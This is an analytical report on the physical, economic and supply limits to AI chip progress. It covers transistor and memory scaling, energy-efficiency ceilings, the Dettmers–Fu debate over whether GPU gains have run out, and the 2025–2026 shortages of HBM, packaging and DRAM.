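Transistors have improved faster than the copper wires that connect them. A narrower wire has more resistance, and very thin copper has even more than its width alone would suggest. Electrons scatter off the wire's surfaces, and the lining that keeps copper out of the surrounding insulator takes up a larger share of the width. Narrowing a wire raises its resistance by more than it lowers its capacitance, so signals take longer to arrive.

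Wires also limit energy efficiency. Their capacitance per centimetre hardly changed in industry roadmaps between 2007 and 2022. A 2004 study attributed about half of a processor's switching power to wires, and Ho and colleagues think the share is now larger. They estimate that a 16-bit calculation uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) and that reading one bit from separate memory chips uses about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes roughly 500 times as much energy as calculating with it, and smaller transistors do little to change that.

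The memory built into processors, called SRAM, has almost stopped shrinking. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* describes an imec roadmap on which one cell, holding one bit, took up 0.023 to 0.025 square micrometres in the 2018 generation and had stopped shrinking by the 2023 generation. A chip as large as the H100 filled entirely with these cells would hold only about 4 gigabytes. AI processors therefore have to keep most of their data on separate chips, and reading it from there takes far more energy.

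### Exposure area and cost

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto the wafer. Standard machines can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at a time. Nvidia's H100 chip, at 814 square millimetres, nearly fills that area, so Nvidia can't add transistors by making a single chip much bigger.

High-NA machines, the next generation, tighten this limit. They print finer detail, but they shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, whereas older machines shrink it fourfold in both. A mask of the same size therefore covers half the area.

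Manufacturers get around the limit on the size of a single chip by joining several chips in one package. TSMC already produces packages with 5.5 times the standard exposure area and plans packages with 14 times that area for 2028, each with room for about ten large processor chips (TSMC, 2026). Larger packages allow more computing power per package but don't make each transistor cheaper.

A transistor's cost is the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. On imec's current plan, the next full generation fits about 22% more logic into the same area. If its wafers cost over 22% more and the share of working chips stays the same, each transistor will cost more. The IEEE roadmap engineers expected shrinking to keep reducing chip costs only until about 2024. Bits&Chips reports that costs have been rising while gains in power and speed have been slowing for more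 than a decade. Chipmakers rarely publish wafer prices, so outsiders can't easily tell whether cost per transistor has already stopped falling.

### What "2 nanometres" means

TSMC's newest process in volume production is called N2, or 2 nm, but nothing on the chip measures 2 nm. Process names stopped matching real dimensions years ago and now only mark generations (*Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, 2026).

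Two measured lengths, gate pitch and cell height, are more informative. Gate pitch is the distance from the centre of one gate to the centre of the next, and cell height is the height of the standard blocks designers use to build logic. Their product is a good proxy for the area that a given piece of logic needs. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives both lengths for each planned generation.

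| Process name | Expected | Gate pitch × cell height | Area relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 ("2 nm") | now | 48 × 132 nm | 1.00 |
| A14 ("1.4 nm") | 2028 | 45 × 115 nm | 0.82 |
| A10 ("1 nm") | 2030–2031 | 42 × 98 nm | 0.65 |
| A7 ("0.7 nm") | 2033 | 42 × 80 nm | 0.53 |
| A5 ("0.5 nm") | 2035–2036 | 42 × 64 nm | 0.42 |
| A3 ("0.3 nm") | 2038 | 39 × 50 nm | 0.31 |

If the node names were literal measurements, features would shrink almost sevenfold in each direction over twelve years, and density would rise about 44-fold. The measured dimensions imply a 3.2-fold rise in density. That is 1.7 doublings, or about one every seven years, compared with the six doublings Moore's law would predict over the same period. The gate pitch barely changes, and most of the gain comes from shorter cells.

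### What the industry plans

Most of the planned steps add height or rearrange the chip, and few make the transistor itself much smaller. The industry is partly moving towards the three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil expected.

| Step | What it changes | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanosheet transistors | The gate surrounds the channel on all four sides | In volume production |
| Power from the back of the chip | Power lines no longer compete with signal wires for space | Entering production |
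| High-NA lithography | Machines print details of 8 nm, down from 13 nm | First commercial machine installed |
| Stacking of complete A14 chips | Data travels shorter distances between chips | Planned for 2029 |
| Ruthenium wires | Lower resistance than copper at very small widths | In development for about 2031 |
| Stacked transistors (CFET) | One transistor of each CMOS pair sits on top of the other | Research, expected from 2033 or 2034 |
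| Two-dimensional materials | Layers a few atoms thick replace the silicon channel | Research, expected in the early 2040s |

TSMC began volume production of nanosheet transistors in the last quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*. Measurements that TSMC's engineers presented before the launch, summarised by Semiconductor Digest, showed that the transistors could run 14–15% faster than the previous generation at the same power, or use 24–35% less power.

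Intel's first commercial High-NA machine passed its acceptance tests in December 2025. TSMC has no plans to use High-NA in any process through 2029 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, 2026). TSMC's near-term improvements are small. Its A13 process, due in 2029, takes up 6% less area than A14, due in 2028.

Stacking the two transistors of each pair is the most important step after 2030, because it removes the gap that now separates them. TSMC has demonstrated stacked memory cells about 30% smaller than comparable nanosheet cells, and imec has built working stacked transistors in the lab. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* (February 2026) reports simulations of a 15-stage test circuit at the dimensions of the A7, A5 and A3 generations. As cells shrink, the channels get narrower and carry less current, so each generation needs additional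 changes just to match the speed of the one before. For A3, these include cutting the two transistors' channels along different crystal directions, which raises the current by up to 20%.

Stacking also makes cooling harder, because more transistors produce heat over the same area. The plan for two-dimensional materials is the least certain. Intel (2023) announced prototype transistors made from these materials, but a factory would need to make billions of them on every chip with hardly any defects.

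Because the memory cell has stopped shrinking, imec plans to move some memory into the layer of silicon beneath the processor. On its roadmap, memory density in that layer rises from about 40 to 300 megabits per square millimetre by around 2041.

These dates have tended to slip. An earlier imec roadmap put the A2 process in 2036, and the May 2026 version puts it around 2041. The roadmap Mujtaba describes is slower still, with A3 in 2040 and the first two-dimensional channels in 2043. Its dates mark the end of development, not the start of production.

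### The minimum energy of a calculation

Thermodynamics sets a lower limit on the energy that ordinary computing needs. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is some 250 million times Landauer's limit for a single bit. Each operation involves many bits, so this ratio overstates the chip's inefficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800 transistors, of which typically about a tenth switch at a time. If each transistor that switches erases one bit, the gap narrows to about 500,000 times. A bit also needs 10 to 100 times the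 minimum energy to withstand random thermal disturbance, which narrows the gap to between 5,000 and 50,000 times.

To find a more realistic ceiling, Ho and colleagues added the energy of the wires to that of the transistors:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

They then chose a range for each quantity that an extremely well-optimised chip might reach.

| Quantity | Range | Main reason for the range |
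|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per 4-bit operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | Smallest known multiplier, with and without control circuits |
| Wire capacitance per metre, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | Between today's value and a tenth of it |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | About five times the gate pitch |
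| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Circuit studies and the IEEE roadmap |

They drew values at random from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency each time. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of about five, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

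The estimated distance from the ceiling depends heavily on the conversion between 4-bit and 16-bit operations. On existing chips, halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed rather than quadrupling it. If an H100-class chip did four times as many 4-bit as 16-bit operations per joule, it would be about a factor of 840 below the 4-bit ceiling.

The ceiling applies only to conventional chips, which turn nearly all the energy of each switch into heat. Reversible circuits could in principle recover much of that energy and lose less than Landauer's limit, but they would require a complete redesign. The estimate also excludes analogue and optical computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, and engineered nanomaterials, a category that probably includes the two-dimensional channels on imec's roadmap.

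Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computation can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Even if the chip were free, computing on it would still cost about one-eleventh as much, and that cost would fall further only if efficiency improved or electricity prices dropped.

### A forecast that chips would level off by 2035

In 2022, Epoch AI forecast a date for the limit, using data on 1,948 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip most AI runs on, released between 2006 and 2021. Process size and the number of cores, the units that calculate in parallel, explained 95% of the variation in the GPUs' performance. Epoch AI assumed that process size would keep shrinking at its historical rate until it reached a minimum above 0.7 nm and probably below 3 nm. After that, designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors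 for each, until that also reached a limit.

The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

The plateau was predicted to begin in 2027 at the earliest, so the chips of 2026 can't yet test the prediction. But its main assumption already looks wrong. Epoch AI used process names to approximate transistor size and applied a physical limit of 0.7 nm to them, although these names no longer correspond to a physical length. On imec's roadmap, the "0.7 nm" process arrives in 2033 with gates still 42 nm apart, and three more generations follow. The predicted date of 2030 is nonetheless close to when imec expects this spacing to stop shrinking.

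The ceiling on performance also matters less for AI than it appears to, because the forecast left out tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most AI calculations at lower precision. With them, the H100 already performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI said it had not allowed for three-dimensional designs either, which are now central to the industry's plans.

### How many doublings remain

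A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. At one doubling every 2.7 years, that takes about 21 years from the H100's release in 2022, until about 2043. The one-standard-deviation range is 5.4 to 10 doublings, which puts the date between about 2037 and 2049. If efficiency has kept to this trend since 2022, about six of the 7.7 doublings remain.

Forecasts of very capable AI by 2030 require much less improvement than that. Continuing the trend from 2022 to 2030 takes three doublings, or an eightfold improvement. If the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the ceiling lies below that level is only about 2%. The energy limit is therefore a weak argument against those forecasts, though a good reason to expect a slowdown later.

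Better manufacturing alone won't keep efficiency on its recent trend. The power saving from TSMC's latest generation makes chips 1.3 to 1.5 times as efficient, and chipmakers now introduce a full generation about every three years. At that pace, efficiency would double every five to eight years, and the remaining six doublings would take 30 to 47 years. The rest of the improvement needed to stay on trend would have to come from chip design and from arithmetic with fewer bits.

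## Have AI chips stopped improving?

AI chips are still improving, but much of the recent gain came from steps that designers can't repeat many times. Between 2020 and 2024, the peak speed of Nvidia's leading chip rose 29-fold if each year's chip uses its fastest floating-point format, but only 7-fold if both use 16-bit numbers. The best-known argument that such gains have run out comes from Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI who specialises in running models with fewer bits per number.

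### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers (2025) argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that moving data limits AI chips. A chip can only calculate with numbers that are next to its arithmetic circuits, and bringing them there takes more time and energy the further they travel. Smaller transistors reduce the time and energy needed for arithmetic more than for moving data, so designers have given memory a growing share of each chip. Dettmers writes that engineers could easily put 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations per second) on one chip, but that memory could never supply data fast enough to keep up.

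He then claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Later progress, he says, came from features that each help only once: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits specialised for AI (tensor cores), high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hardware that moves blocks of data in the background, 8-bit arithmetic and finally 4-bit arithmetic. He thinks no such features are left. He still expects faster HBM, and cheaper chips through better packaging. He expects the gains from better design of whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

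Dettmers concluded from this in December 2025 that AI had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". Better models need exponentially more computation, and he argues that improving GPUs used to cancel out that growth, so developers' costs rose only linearly. But costs were already rising exponentially while chips improved, with the cost of a leading AI system more than doubling every year.

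### Why distance matters

A processor stores data in several layers of memory. The fastest layer is tiny and is right beside the arithmetic circuits. Larger caches are further away on the same chip, and most of an AI model is stored in HBM, on separate chips in the same package. Nvidia's H100 has 50 megabytes of second-level cache and 80 gigabytes of HBM. Dettmers points out that the caches all use the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because signals have further to travel.

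He says the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay along a plain wire, because its resistance and capacitance both increase with length. Designers place amplifiers along the wire, which makes the delay roughly proportional to length. The energy used is also roughly proportional to length, but moving data to or from HBM still takes a great deal of it.

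The 10-exaflop chip would need about 8,900 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth to have the same ratio of bandwidth to computing speed as Nvidia's B200, which has 8 terabytes per second. Heat is another reason nobody builds one. At the B200's energy per 4-bit operation, the chip would give off about 1.1 megawatts and overheat.

### When the arithmetic circuits sit idle

Language models write one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as Srivastava, Modi and colleagues explain in a post for the cloud company DigitalOcean.

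A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, or 140 gigabytes, can run on one B200. The chip reads 8 terabytes per second and performs up to 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight.

- Reading the weights: 140 GB ÷ 8,000 GB/s = 17.5 milliseconds
- Arithmetic: 140 billion operations ÷ 2,250 trillion per second = 0.06 milliseconds

With a single user, the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. When there are many users, the chip can read the weights once and apply them to everyone's next token. The reading time stays at 17.5 milliseconds while the arithmetic time grows by 0.06 milliseconds per user, so the two become equal at about 280 users. With fewer users than that, faster arithmetic would make almost no difference.

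Long conversations make the problem worse. The model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and each user needs a separate one. In a model built like Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Reading it takes 4.1 milliseconds for every new token, while the arithmetic for that user takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Adding users no longer helps, because each one adds over 20 times as much reading time as arithmetic time. Even with perfect software, the chip can't get above 5% of its peak speed on this task.

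Large models also run on several chips at once, which adds network delays. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, includes these delays in a model of the trade-off between cost per token and how fast each user receives tokens.

Comparing Nvidia's H200 and H100 chips directly tests how much memory matters. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture-capital firm Wing, the H200 uses the same silicon as the H100 and has the same arithmetic speed, but its larger, faster memory lets it run a 70-billion-weight Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast. The H200's memory bandwidth is only 43% higher, so the rest of the gain probably comes from its larger memory capacity, which lets it serve more users at once.

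HBM has eased the shortage of bandwidth but has not reduced latency, the delay before data start to arrive. According to Stanford lecture slides, it has 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary memory modules and uses a quarter of the power per access, but its latency is similar or slightly worse. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that GPU memory bandwidth has grown roughly two- to threefold per generation, with no improvement in latency.

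### Why halving the bits can't continue

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. In practice, each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Multipliers for shorter numbers need fewer transistors, so more of them fit on a chip, and the same memory bandwidth delivers twice as many numbers. In the example above, 4-bit weights would cut the reading time from 17.5 to 4.4 milliseconds.

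A 4-bit number format can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit. Even 4-bit formats need extra measures to be accurate enough, usually a scaling factor shared by each small group of numbers. Dettmers, who has studied which formats work best, argues that new ones will only trade memory savings against speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also finds little or no room for shorter formats, though some engineers expect models to settle near 2 bits per weight.

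But developers haven't yet taken full advantage of 4-bit arithmetic. The published weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, use 4 bits in some layers and 8 in others, according to SemiAnalysis. Training is more sensitive to rounding errors than running a finished model is. In recent experiments, researchers trained a model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, switched to 16 bits near the end, and reached the same prediction error as with 16 bits throughout. If this works for the largest models, developers who still train in 16 bits could get up to four times the peak speed from chips already on sale.

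### Four generations compared

The table gives peak speeds from Nvidia's datasheets for dense arithmetic, which excludes "sparsity", a mode that skips some of the calculations. Memory figures for the H100 and B200 match those in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. A picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 989 trillion | 2,250 trillion | – |
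| Fastest floating-point format | 312 trillion (16-bit) | 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 9,000 trillion (4-bit) | – |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Rated power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,000 W | – |
| Energy per 16-bit operation | 1.28 pJ | 0.71 pJ | 0.44 pJ | – |
| Price | – | $34,000 | about $39,000 | – |

Nvidia doesn't publish list prices, so the H100 figure is Epoch AI's estimate of its release price. The B200 figure follows from Epoch AI's finding that Blackwell chips offer about twice the H100's performance per dollar. Nvidia's headline speed for Rubin, 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, relies on sparsity, so it isn't comparable with the others.

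Engineers call the widening gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth the memory wall. From the A100 to the H100, 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 3.2-fold but bandwidth only 1.6-fold. From the H100 to the B200, the two rose almost equally, with speed up 2.3-fold and bandwidth 2.4-fold. Rubin's bandwidth is 2.4 times the B200's, though lower than Nvidia had planned. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reports that Nvidia cut it from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, and cut the speed of the links between chips from 3.6 to 3.0. ServerNews's *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin* (2026) also reports that Nvidia lowered both speeds.

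The 29-fold rise in peak speed from the A100 to the B200 breaks down as follows.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4× | 41% |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | 2× | 21% |
| More transistors on each piece (54 to 104 billion) | 1.9× | 19% |
| Everything else, including clock speed and circuit design | 1.9× | 19% |

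Dettmers is therefore right that lower precision was the largest single source of improvement and that better transistors contributed modestly. Each half of the B200 is only about 14% faster than an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia can keep adding silicon to each package, but the extra silicon costs money and uses power.

Energy efficiency improved steadily even at equal precision. A B200 does 2.9 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as an A100, a doubling every 2.6 years, which is close to the long-run trend.

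### Did performance per dollar peak in 2018?

Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s and that Blackwell chips continue the trend. Its price data therefore don't support a peak in 2018.

Part of this growth comes from lower precision. According to Epoch AI, the H100 costs six times as much as the P100 of 2016 and performs 17 times as much computation per dollar, which makes it about 100 times as fast. That is roughly the ratio of the H100's 8-bit speed to the P100's 16-bit speed of 21 trillion operations per second. If both chips use 16-bit numbers, the gain per dollar falls to about eightfold, and much of that comes from tensor cores.

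The step from the H100 to Blackwell is a cleaner test because Epoch AI measured both in 8-bit operations. Performance per dollar still roughly doubled, probably because Nvidia could put in twice as much silicon without doubling the price. Silicon makes up only a small part of what these chips sell for.

If Dettmers counts extra silicon, like every other improvement, as a one-off gain that soon runs out, his claim that performance peaked in 2018 no longer predicts what buyers get for their money. His dates are also doubtful. Nvidia's P100 already had HBM and 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, and the V100 added tensor cores in 2017, so three of the six features on his list came before the supposed peak.

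### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers in his own essay that December. Fu is also a vice-president of Together AI, which sells AI computing, so it gains if customers expect more from existing chips. The two later debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

Fu mainly argues that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity, according to a summary by his employer, Together AI (*Research POV*, 2025). Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and systems that serve users often reach less than 10%. He expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to recover much of the difference.

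Raising utilisation in training from 20% to 40% would double the useful output of every chip, equal to about two and a half years of progress in performance per dollar. But even perfect utilisation would only multiply output by five, and the training compute of leading models has been growing fivefold every year.

Fu's figure overstates how much performance software can recover when chips are serving users. In the worked example, a chip reading a long conversation can't exceed 5% of its peak arithmetic speed, even with perfect software. Nvidia's chips draw only about 45–60% of their rated power while generating text, which also suggests that much of the chip is waiting for data.

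A fairer test compares a chip's real speed with the speed that its memory and network connections allow. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for these limits. When Epoch AI checked the index on the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, reached about half the calculated speed, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). If the calculation is right, better software could roughly double the speed in that case, whereas a utilisation below 10% would wrongly suggest room for a tenfold gain.

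Redesigning the models might achieve more. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that adapting the model, software and chip to one another can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. He gives the example of DeepSeek, which designed parts of its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. A hundredfold gain would require six or seven doublings that were largely independent of one another.

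Fu also argues that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they couldn't show what the newest chips and largest clusters would make possible. Epoch AI's data support him. Developers typically published the last leading model trained on a given chip 3.9 years after the chip's release. If that pattern holds, they will keep training leading models on Blackwell until about 2028, so existing chips will continue to affect AI progress even if new designs disappoint.

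### What 2026 brought

Dettmers forecast one or two more years of scaling, which would end in December 2026 or December 2027, so the forecast period has not yet run out. Developments in the first year counted against his stronger claim that the last significant generation of GPUs had already appeared.

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from Epoch AI's index, which assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones per request. Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the capacity to run agents but only half of the peak 8-bit speed.

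On the index, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s. Blackwell's memory is only 1.7 times as fast as the H200's, so most of the advantage must come from other changes, such as larger memory, 4-bit arithmetic and faster links between the chips in a rack. These are largely the kinds of improvement Dettmers described as one-off or close to exhausted, but they were large enough to outweigh slow progress in the silicon itself.

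The next step is smaller, as Rubin has about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per chip in Epoch AI's model. Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total.

Nvidia (2026) claims much more, a tenfold gain in agent throughput over the previous platform. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company also promises about ten times as many tokens per megawatt and a tenth of the cost per token. Nvidia compares complete systems and uses the older GB200 for its cost figure, whereas Epoch AI compares single chips and starts from the faster GB300. Nvidia also has an interest in reporting large gains. Epoch AI's figure is safer for a forecast, though it too is calculated, not measured.

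Rack-level gains had not run out by late 2026, but they may pause. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) describes rumours that Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, has slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems but did not address the rumours. A delay might fit Dettmers's forecast, but it would not show that engineers had reached a physical limit.

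### An older prediction

Dettmers had predicted an early end to hardware progress before. In an older comment debated on a forum, he named limits such as the speed of light and heat removal, and expected computing to reach all of them "within a couple of years". He thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic and anything beyond that was wishful thinking.

The comment doesn't define capability, so it is hard to check. If it means energy efficiency, a hundredfold improvement is within the range that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips. But at the recent rate, that would take about 18 years. Doing it within a couple of years would require progress several times faster than it has ever been, so his estimate of how much chips can still improve is much more plausible than his date.

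One forum reader objected that people had wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law for years. The reader added that physical limits apply to a chip's performance, not its price, which manufacturers can keep lowering as they gain experience and make more chips.

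## Could materials, memory or chip packaging run short?

Memory is already scarce, and it is the input to AI chips most likely to slow the growth of computing power before 2028. Advanced packaging was the most constrained step in chip production in late 2024, but TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity within a year. Chipmakers have also withstood two serious disruptions to raw material supplies: a Chinese ban on gallium exports to the United States, and the loss of about a third of the world's helium supply. Prices rose both times, but no chip factory appears to have closed as a result.

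### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip takes about four months to make. A factory prints the processor's circuits on a silicon wafer, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest layers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. TSMC then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin base that wires them together, a step called advanced packaging. Nearly all high-end AI chips use TSMC's version, CoWoS. The assembly sits on a substrate, a small circuit board stiffened with woven glass cloth.

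Each chip needs a fixed amount of every input, so the scarcest input limits output:

number of chips = min(L/l, H/h, P/p)

Here L, H and P are the available supplies of logic wafers, HBM and packaging, and l, h and p are the amounts one chip needs. If HBM is the scarcest, extra logic wafers add no chips. A chip also can't be completed without a substrate, although substrates cost far less than HBM. Epoch AI's data don't track substrates or glass cloth separately, so we can't tell from them whether either ran short.

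In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much of the main inputs the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. They took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers, meaning the 3 to 5 nm generations. The estimate has three steps:

1. Use sales and inventories to work out how many chips each designer made, and when each chip used its inputs.
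2. Convert the chips into wafers, packaging and memory, allowing for parts that fail.
3. Divide by the estimated world supply of each input.

Supply is hard to measure because companies rarely publish how much they produce. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. TSMC has roughly 90% of the market, so the world total was about 445,000. Epoch AI relies on memory makers' estimates of the market for HBM and on analysts' reports for packaging.

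A fuller Epoch AI dataset gives slightly lower shares.

| Input | Main suppliers | Four designers' share of supply, 2025 | Their spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 90% | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 87% | $8.3 billion |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC | 10% | $7.0 billion |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has had sold-out order books and rising prices, which are better evidence of scarcity than the large share that AI companies buy. Manufacturers make HBM mainly for AI chips, so AI companies would buy most of it even during a glut. But their large share means they can't get much more by outbidding other customers, so growth in their supply has to come from new capacity.

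Logic is different because AI companies can still take wafers from makers of phones and other products. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined. The four designers' share of advanced logic rose from about 7% in 2024 to 10% in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach half around 2030. This assumes that total supply also keeps growing quickly, as in 2025, when it rose by about half.

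Lithography is probably not the immediate limit either. AI chips used about a tenth of advanced logic wafers, so they presumably took a similar share of the EUV machines' time in logic factories. ASML's output would matter more if logic and memory makers all expanded at once, which they have begun to do. In March 2026 SK Hynix placed a record $7.9 billion order for EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

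### How the packaging bottleneck eased

The four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025, because TSMC added capacity faster than they could use it.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month | Growth (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
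| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4× |

The packaging shortage of early 2025 ended within months, so a forecast that extrapolated it would have been wrong. Packaging capacity is expected to grow more slowly in 2026, which could bring the shortage back unless each packaged wafer carries more computing power.

HBM became scarcer as the packaging shortage eased. The four designers' share of HBM supply rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's newest chips were the main cause, since a B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and an H100 only 80. American export controls hid some of the shortage at first by cutting Chinese purchases from December 2024, which left more HBM for American designers.

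Supply still grew very fast during this squeeze. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. That growth reflects faster memory as well as more of it.

### The memory shortage of 2026

By late 2026 the shortage had spread from HBM to ordinary DRAM, the working memory in servers, phones and PCs. HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, and the same three companies make nearly all of both. They can therefore make more HBM by converting factory space now used for ordinary memory, but this leaves less ordinary memory for other buyers. Comparing Epoch AI's figures with market totals suggests that HBM brought in about 22% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

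The price of a common 16-gigabit memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter was nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier. Shipments measured in bits grew only about 4%, so nearly all the extra revenue came from higher prices.

SK Hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that the company has sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029. But Clubic's *Mauvaise nouvelle : la crise de la RAM va durer*, a French report on the company's October results, says 14 customers have signed contracts for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and includes 2029 only by counting orders still under negotiation.

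SK Hynix has an interest in this forecast, because customers who fear a long shortage will sign long contracts at high prices. Memory also has a long history of shortages that ended in gluts. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Howell (2026) warns of future overcapacity. The forecast is more reliable for the next two years, since major new factories won't open until 2028. The research firm Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, or about 22% a year.

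That is far below the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in AI computing power sold. AI companies can exceed the industry's growth rate only by taking memory from other buyers or needing less memory for each calculation. They are already taking it from other buyers. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, and one American defence supplier learned that its servers had gone to a "more important order". Kim Dong-won of KB Securities expects DRAM demand to grow 25% in 2027 and supply to grow 18%, with major customers getting only about 70% of what they want, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI server buyers face surprise price hikes after signing contracts*.

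The largest AI companies are the best protected from the memory shortage. Han (2026) reports in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* that memory makers have committed up to 70% of their capacity to contracts of three to five years. Some customers pay 25–30% in advance or help to finance new factories. These contracts may delay the shortage's effect on the leading developers while making it worse for everyone else.

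### What higher prices do to growth

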